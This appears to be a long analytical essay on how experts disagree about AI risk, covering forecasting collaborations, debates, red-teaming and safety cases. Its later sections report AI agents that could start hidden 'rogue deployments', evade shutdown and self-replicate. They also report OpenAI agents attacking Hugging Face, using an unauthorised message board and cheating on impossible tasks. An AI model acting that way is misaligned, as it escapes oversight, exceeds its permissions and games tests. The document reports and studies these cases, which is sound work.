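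The section on human rights and democracy says that AI creates "significant opportunities" as well as risks, but none of its 12 key points describes an opportunity. The panel should either have given good evidence of benefits to democracy or not called the opportunities significant. The section on well-being does this better. It reports that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as well as human company can, but can also make people dependent.

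Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Both reports also summarise much of the same research.

The UN panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. Its report lists questions that the evidence can't yet answer, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, and notes that experts dispute how far AI interfered in recent elections. But it doesn't say how many of the 40 members doubt each finding. According to a disclaimer, the report represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point, so members can sign it even if they find a passage far too alarming or far too mild. The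 panel could ask its members to rate each main finding anonymously, as the 272 experts in the Delphi study rated risks, and print the spread of ratings beside it.

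## Open dialogue and structured debate

Scientists who disagree about AI risk can debate before an audience, where each side tries to persuade the listeners. They can also explain their views to each other in an open exchange, and each may come to understand a view they still reject. In an adversarial collaboration, they plan a joint study to find or test what divides them, and say beforehand which results would count against their own side. People can easily expect too much of these formats, for instance that a good public debate will show who is right.

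### Persuading an audience

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of the safety organisation MIRI spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models may be good at interpreting human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

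Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the event. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered both times. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies go on developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range (midpoint 50%) to the 60–80% range (midpoint 70%). This makes the effect look larger than it was, because the median can only jump from one midpoint to another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

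People who had heard less about the subject were more likely to raise their estimates:

| Heard about AI risk before | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments. A simpler explanation is that they had heard Soares's case before. Someone who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't change her view when she hears it again. There were also only ten experts. If each had the same 22% chance of moving up as the people one row above, there would still be about an 8% chance that none did.

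The survey can't show whether anyone's estimate became more accurate, since nobody knows the right answer. Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they take as further evidence of genuine belief updating. But a persuasive speaker with a false theory could have the same effect on people who had never heard the counterarguments. Confidence rose most among people who had heard only a little beforehand, and the hour's only guest was from one side.

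The audience also knew from the title roughly what they would hear. A listener who properly allows for that can't expect in advance to move in a particular direction, yet 29 moved up and only six down. Perhaps Soares's arguments were better than most had expected, or perhaps the listeners forgot to allow for hearing one side's best case. An organiser could find out more by sending half of a group of newcomers to hear Soares and the other half to hear an equally skilled sceptic. If both halves moved towards the speaker they heard, the shifts would be better evidence of how talks persuade people than of how risky AI is.

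There are also more ordinary reasons for caution. The speaker and the interviewer wrote the study. The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median answer before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left early because they weren't convinced. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the missing answers, and add that people who have just heard such a talk may feel pressure to report more worry.

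### Agreeing on a test

Adversarial collaboration works best when an experiment can settle the dispute. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a good example. Two camps of researchers agreed that people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. They disagreed about whether people overestimate it more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where they live.

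Language models extracted the competing claims, organised them and suggested experiments. The researchers refined these suggestions into two preregistered experiments, which varied the ethnicity of the faces and of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated local minorities more. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their method with an adversarial collaboration without AI, so the language models may have contributed little. They suggest that an AI tool can make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. Using one this way would need more care in a dispute about AI risk, because companies with a stake in the answer build the models, and Yang's agents analysed the same data differently when it was labelled differently. The organisers could at least swap the names of the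 two sides and check whether the model still describes the disagreement the same way.

Most adversarial collaborations don't seem to end in clear convergence. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, and 24% said that nobody had. About 41% gave answers too complicated to classify, such as that the work had shown when each side's intuition holds. One respondent objected to the question: "Scientists' priors are not relevant for science!"

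The search for a fair test can also lead people to a trivial one. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that organisers who want an experiment for which every theory makes a prediction may have to settle for one that concerns only a peripheral part of each theory. Failing such a test does little to weaken a theory. The problem is acute for AI risk because the dispute is about what will happen by 2100, and any test that people can use soon has to be about something else.

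### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk. Few people had changed their minds in its 2022 tournament, and some readers, including the blogger Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the new project, which gave a smaller group more time and more help. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration instead of the original's "potential and pitfalls".

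The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Most of the concerned participants were AI safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew the field. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and working wouldn't count.

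Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with an opponent. Both had to summarise the other's view before looking for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum discussions turned hostile. The sceptics also got a reading list on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

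| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this slight convergence had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because the public and policymakers had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the project, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose while their mean fell, so the group did not clearly move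 in either direction.

The organisers chose people whose views were far apart and left out anyone in the middle, so the gap between the medians shouldn't be read as the gap between typical AI researchers. Open Philanthropy paid for the project and its staff recommended the first concerned participants, so the concerned group may represent one social network better than worried scientists in general. With 11 people on each side, a few different recruits could have changed either median a good deal. At the end, the most worried sceptic (2%) and the least worried concerned participant (2.4%) gave almost the same estimate.

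### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The first, which Alexander had suggested, was that people hadn't engaged with or understood the other side's arguments. In a final survey, the researchers asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. Participants' summaries of the opposing case mostly matched the arguments that side gave. Concerned participants correctly reported the sceptics' view that killing everyone is very hard and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Sceptics correctly reported the concerned participants' view that alignment is a hard technical problem and that competition makes developers careless.

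A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the concerned group's list began with the point that human survival also requires many things to go right. The sceptics' version of the concerned case left this out, although it is a good, direct objection to their own leading argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Either outcome looks unlikely once someone has divided it into enough steps. If survival takes five successes with a probability of 80% each, its overall probability is 33%, but one can equally describe extinction as five failures at 80% each and get 33% for that.

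The project was also a better test of whether sceptics could be persuaded to worry than of whether concerned participants could be reassured, since the sceptics had the extra reading and spent far more time. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement "moderate" and allow that a deeper understanding may take longer than eight weeks. That seems about right, because ignorance of the basic arguments can't explain a gap that remained after 80 hours of work, but a subtler misunderstanding might.

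### What a crux is worth

Another possible explanation was that the two groups expected different things to happen by 2030. To test it, participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if it happened.

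Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the cruxes by value of information, which is how much a person can expect to learn from the answer. A crux has little value to someone who is nearly sure the event won't happen, even if the event would greatly change her estimate of AI risk. The median sceptic would raise that estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030 with large and growing numbers of deaths, but gave such disasters only about a 0.2% chance.

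Take a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She names a crux that she thinks has a 20% chance of happening, for instance a breakthrough in making AI safe. If it happens, she will go down to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will go up to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. To find the value of the crux, one needs a measure of how uncertain she is. The usual one, for a probability p, is

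uncertainty(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Her uncertainty is zero if she is sure either way and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. At 25% it is 0.811. If the crux happens, it falls to 0.335, and if not, it rises slightly to 0.878, because her probability moves to 29.7%, which is closer to an even chance. The average, weighted by the 20% and 80% chances of those outcomes, is 0.769. She can therefore expect the answer to remove 0.042 of her 0.811, or about 5%.

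The question is expected to remove only five per cent of her uncertainty. One answer might cut her estimate to a quarter, but four times out of five she will get the other, which moves her estimate by less than five points. The five per cent figure is typical of the project's findings. For the median concerned participant, the best question in the whole set would remove 5.3% of the uncertainty, and for the median sceptic 9.5%.

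The most valuable question for sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that they had halved their estimates. Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such people would have changed their minds for a good reason. Relying on peers in this way is sensible for any one person, but if everyone waits for someone else to change their mind first, the whole group's views could stay the same.

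The median member of either group would have learned nothing about extinction risk from the answers to six of the questions. These included whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year or more, whether Democrats and Republicans would split over AI, and whether the US government would require testing before release. People often argue about these topics, but doing so seems unlikely to change anyone's mind about extinction. Some questions may have been uninformative only because of their wording. One was whether there would be four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing instrumental goals such as gathering resources, which one of the concerned participants thought would be too easy to demonstrate to mean much.

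These rankings are rough. Most are based on ten-minute forecasts from about twenty people, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated what participants would believe if an event didn't happen. They also say that with so few people, chance could explain much of the order below the top few questions.

### The best shared crux

A question can be valuable to both sides without bringing them together, so Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for the one that would shrink the gap most. That question was whether METR, or a group like it, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. METR is an organisation that tests whether advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks. The question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

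For the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, the forecasts were as follows.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the evaluators say yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would move both estimates in the same direction, but nearly all the change would be in Yael's, so the gap would widen. Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combine into about 22%. With those weights, the gap would shrink on average by one point, to about 21.7 points, a reduction of between 4% and 5%. On the logarithmic scale they prefer, the reduction is 5.35%.

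The predicted convergence comes entirely from Yael and Blake's disagreement about how likely a yes is, so its small size has little to do with METR. Yael can't expect the answer to change her estimate on average, because her two possible new estimates, weighted by her own 31.5% probability of a yes, average 22.9%, which is her current estimate. She would therefore expect the gap to stay at 22.7 points. Blake thinks a yes is less likely, so he expects her estimate to fall by almost two points. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute makes the general point that two people would probably disagree less already if one question could be expected to close a large gap between them.

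In a hypothetical ideal crux, Alice puts extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but they agree that it is 90% likely if AI sets off explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, which Alice thinks is 1% likely and Bob 44%, so by 2030 they will agree almost completely. Hardly any of the real disagreement had this form. The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1%, since that alone would make her current estimate too low.

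The crux is whether models can acquire resources and evade being switched off in the wild, and part of the answer may have arrived early. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. This is not enough to answer yes, because an agent that can start a rogue deployment may be unable to keep it going once people notice.

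Still, the median sceptic in 2023 gave only a 1% chance of a yes by the end of 2030, and METR's finding makes that look too low. Suppose a sceptic now puts the chance at 30%. She had said her risk estimate would rise to 1% after a yes and stay at 0.1% otherwise, so to be consistent she should now estimate about 0.37%, nearly four times her original figure. The median concerned participant, who had said her estimate would be 25% after a yes, should hardly change it. Some concerned participants even thought a yes might be mildly good news, because it would mean evaluators had caught the problem in time.

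A yes would barely narrow the gap between the medians, from 24.9 to 24 percentage points, but it would raise the sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%. That is just the level at which the trillion-dollar precaution from the earlier example is worth its cost. Resolving a crux could therefore help the two sides a lot in agreeing on what to do, even if they still disagree almost as much about the probability.

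### Over a thousand years

The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, but the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

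At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When the bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

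The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree more about timing than about whether AI is dangerous. Several sceptics described their own estimates as worryingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The agreement is weaker than it looks, though. A steady risk of only 0.036% a year adds up to 30% over a thousand years, so nearly anyone who thinks the yearly risk is more than negligible will end up with a large total. The sceptics' figures imply a risk of roughly 0.1% a year in both this century and the next, which doesn't suggest that they expect the danger to begin only after 2100. The broader definition also matters as much as the longer period. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times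 the sceptics', but its median for the broader outcomes by then was less than five times as high.

Nobody has a track record on such long-range questions. Rosenberg and colleagues cite evidence that experts can beat simple base rates over 25 years on some topics, though they forecast much less accurately than over one or two years. People who give a forecast for the year 3000 may be doing little more than expressing their uncertainty. The answers do at least clarify what the sceptics believe. The sceptics expect many important tasks to go on needing people, and physical skills to lag behind mental ones. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

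The remaining explanation was a difference in outlook that extends beyond AI, especially in how much people trust theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary objected that this counts as a difference in outlook only if the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. If the group trusts them only about AI, that may be special pleading. Another reader replied that people who predict a break with history have to argue from theory because no precedent supports them. The institute lists other debates as a subject for future research, so either reader could still be right.

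### A joint statement

Some of the best-known opponents in the debate have discussed their differences less formally. In July 2025, Kapoor and one member of the AI Futures Project, which rejects his view of AI as a normal technology, attended a two-day workshop hosted by CSET, an American research centre. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, didn't find any. Nicholas Carlini, who was also there, brought a wider group together and drafted a statement, which the others, including Narayanan, rewrote until everyone was satisfied. The magazine Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points of agreement.

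Both sides define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all, and that it probably won't arrive before 2029. At the time, three members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

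Opponents who write a text together can always reach agreement by making it vague, and parts of this one are so vague that almost no outcome could prove them wrong. For example, the group considers it "possible" that AI will match expert humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and none of its members would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

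Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if people develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. Few people in this debate have said so plainly what would count against their view. Unfortunately, this evidence would arrive together with the strong AGI that the other side fears, leaving no time to prepare. The group says it is working on measures that would show sooner which future is coming.

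The policy points are probably the most useful. Both sides say that AI alignment is unsolved and that nobody should let current AI control critical systems on its own. They want developers to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to examine the systems, and governments to build their own expertise. Both would consider it dangerous if a company's AI began improving itself rapidly in secret. Most of these measures would cost little compared with a long pause, so the agreement fits the earlier calculation, in which a sceptic and a worried person both accept inexpensive precautions. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) also tries to turn a polarised argument towards concrete strategies, but it is by five policy analysts and is not a joint statement by two opposing camps.

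The AI Futures Project had earlier called its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", and said that its strongest response to them was its "entire corpus". The later statement shows that people can reject each other's worldview and still want much the same laws, though it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

### Whether failure to converge is failure

One reader of the institute's summary of the 2023 project wrote that if an argument fails to persuade a group of clever people with good forecasting records, that is an extremely strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. How strong a sign it is depends on how likely those people would be to change their minds if the argument were right. Suppose they would keep their view 90% of the time if it were wrong and 60% of the time if it were right. A concerned participant who gave the argument a 20% chance of being right should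 then lower her estimate to about 14%. If they would keep their view only 10% of the time when it was right, she should lower it to less than 3%.

The first case seems closer to the truth. The sceptics said they distrust theoretical arguments and would respond to demonstrations, so they might well have ignored a correct theory. Their record on AI was not strong either, since superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had underestimated its progress. The argument also applies in the other direction, because the sceptics failed to persuade 11 well-informed people that the risk was tiny.

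The project failed as an attempt at persuasion, but it made some explanations of the gap less likely and broke one large dispute into several smaller ones. The groups disagreed about how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to warnings. A biologist could study how hard it would be to kill everyone without having an opinion about AI, and researchers can already look for dangerous goals in existing systems. Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern among podcast guests, whose deepest conflicts were mostly about causes and forecasts.

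The participants also left dated forecasts that others can check. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, while the median sceptic gave 10%. If it does, the result will favour the concerned group's forecast by eight to one, and if it doesn't, the result will favour the sceptics' by four and a half to one. This was one of the questions that wouldn't change anybody's mind about extinction, but it will help show which group forecast the next few years better. The gap between the forecasts also suggests that the near-term agreement in the joint statement may not extend to everyone in the two camps. Narayanan and Kapoor study AI professionally, whereas most of the 2023 sceptics were generalists forecasting in a field they didn't know well.

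The exchange took place just after GPT-4 came out, and participants might choose quite different cruxes today. The Forecasting Research Institute wonders whether a few people who work well together would make more progress with help from researchers and more time in person. They might, but the sceptics' 80 hours made so little difference that more hours alone seem unlikely to help.

The choice of who runs the test may matter more, because opponents who don't trust each other's experts can still settle something if they both trust the tester. An answer to the question about alignment researchers halving their estimates would, on average, have widened the gap by about a tenth, mainly because most sceptics didn't care what those researchers thought. The METR question did better because nearly everyone agreed on which way to revise their estimates after METR's verdict.

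## Red teams and independent reviewers

A verdict from METR can persuade both sceptics of AI risk and people worried about it only if METR looks hard for faults and is free to report them. Organisations have several ways of getting people to look for faults, and tend to call them all red-teaming.

Suppose Ines, the evaluator, reports that her new model can't break into a company's network without help. A red team that tests the model tries to get it to break in unaided. A red team that attacks the assessment looks for flaws in her report, asking for instance whether her simulated network resembles a real one. Both jobs are needed because her report could be badly argued even if every attempt to make the model break in fails, and it could be well argued but leave out an attack that nobody thought of.

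The people on either team may or may not believe what they say. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a conclusion regardless of his own view, while a sincere dissenter argues against it because she thinks it is wrong.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Devil's advocates seem to help. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. In a related technique, dialectical inquiry, the critic also has to propose a rival plan. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that both techniques had improved on the usual approach, in which experts give advice and nobody criticizes it.

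Schwenk compared having a critic with having none. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether an assigned critic is as good as a sincere one. Nemeth explains in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that the groups heard the same arguments in both cases. Some groups knew that the devil's advocate privately agreed with the position he was arguing, some knew that he didn't, and some knew nothing about his views. Groups with a sincere dissenter found more and better solutions than any of these, so even a critic who believed his own arguments was less useful when he had been assigned the role.

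An earlier study had suggested that a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. A company could come out of such an exercise more confident but no better informed. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

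Nemeth's results don't contradict Schwenk's, since an assigned critic can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. But she and her colleagues measured the number and quality of solutions, and people who assess AI risk need a correct answer more than a lot of ideas.

Managers can't order people to disagree sincerely, but they can pick reviewers who already disagree. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 study in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion. But in their own meta-analysis, teams with more disagreement about their work performed worse on average, though this may be because failing teams quarrel more. A company that thinks its model is safe should probably still look for a reviewer who doubts it, and a charity that thinks the model is dangerous should look for one who thinks it's harmless. The reviewer doesn't have to be right,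 because according to Nemeth, even a mistaken challenger frees others from the pull of the majority.

### "Safe anyway"

Engineers often write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before.

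*The Nimrod Review*, a 2009 report that the government commissioned from the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that a widespread assumption had undermined the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. The people involved thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the company acting as the project's independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

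Thirty years of flying was evidence that the aircraft was safe, so the engineers were entitled to a favourable prior. But they were wrong to let it determine how hard they looked for problems. The finished safety case then seemed to add evidence of safety, when it mostly reused the evidence from those 30 years.

The physicist Richard Feynman found something similar while serving on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

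The shuttles' record before the accident could hardly have shown whether the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, or 1 in 100,000, as the managers did. The chance of 24 successful flights in a row is 79% at the engineers' figure and almost 100% at the managers', so that record was only about 1.3 times as likely if the managers were right. The loss of the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely if the engineers were right. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

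Earlier shuttle missions had provided better evidence of the risk than the count of safe flights. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, once by a third of the seal's radius, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers hadn't meant the seals to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong. People who expected the shuttle to be safe had taken it as evidence of safety.

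Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. An engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will usually find some. Leveson would rather have safety engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

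Defenders of safety cases reply that the rules can require such a search. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask assessors to look actively for "defeaters" (reasons to doubt a claim or the evidence for it) and to record how the argument answers each one. This may well help, since it resembles the instruction to consider the opposite, which worked well on students. But a rule can't make anyone search hard, and having an independent adviser didn't ensure a thorough search on the Nimrod project.

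AI developers now write documents much like safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that nobody intended) with eight claims. It also lists four limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report includes a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so hardly an independent reviewer.

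The same report disclosed an untested assumption. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons were off from May 2025 until April 2026 in one channel that contractors used. An assessor who relied on those filters during that time could have reasoned correctly from the false premise that they were running.

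### Outside reviews of risk reports

METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, had put the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), based on drafts with and without redactions, agreed. Three later reviews differed a good deal in their terms:

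| Section reviewed | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the review | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February 2026 report | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Could veto or redact it, did neither | Anthropic's account of a staff survey |
| Misalignment, August 2026 report | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact it, did neither | Minor edits to METR's review |
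| Automated research, August 2026 report | A private version of the report, internal data and staff interviews | Could redact it, and redacted a lot | No revised conclusion by 6 November |

Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer. Donors and public bodies fund METR, which takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

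METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how a careful outsider can find weaknesses in a company's evidence. Anthropic's February report had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to the review, the key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and it appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so 16 people who all put the chance at 45% would have given the same answers as 16 who put it at 0.1%.

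Five employees first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that the company had pressed anyone hard, and the five may well have misread the survey. But some of the other 11 may have misread it too, and Anthropic would have found out only by asking them. This is the same one-sided scrutiny as in Kelly's example of the reader who checks only unwelcome studies.

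METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report's evidence was enough to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating any risky field of science. The absence of such reports is better evidence than the Nimrod's 30 years, because the question was what the model could do and many people were trying to find out. But this evidence became available only after the company had released the model.

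Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing this review, but it let METR say throughout that a review was under way. That made the veto less useful, since readers would have noticed if the review never appeared.

The two reviews of the August report show how much access matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on the report. Reviewers who see only the report can find a gap in its argument but can't discover that a filter is off.

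In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range around that estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. If so, the reviewers' preconceptions can't easily explain what they found.

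Readers can't check much of this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that heavy redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but said the redacted details could help other companies go faster. That is a serious reason, but keeping details from competitors also serves Anthropic's commercial interests.

### The investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at the company's offices over three visits, interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. They couldn't query the main model involved or search the company's systems themselves.

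The reviewers took no fee, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which they needed to analyse the records. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance. OpenAI requested one of them, a fair question about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It had, because an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies, so the reviewers couldn't say whether the company had handled the incident well.

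On the first two visits, the reviewers had about 285 records, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That sample couldn't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. When the reviewers pointed out its limits, OpenAI provided 1,196 records of agents that had used an unauthorised message board, and the reviewers substantially revised their report.

Even the better sample, in which 700 of 1,200 agents (58%) were attackers, includes only agents that found the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, the attackers were 3.5% of the total, although most of the others may never have had the opportunity to attack. People who want to alarm or calm others will quote whichever percentage suits that purpose.

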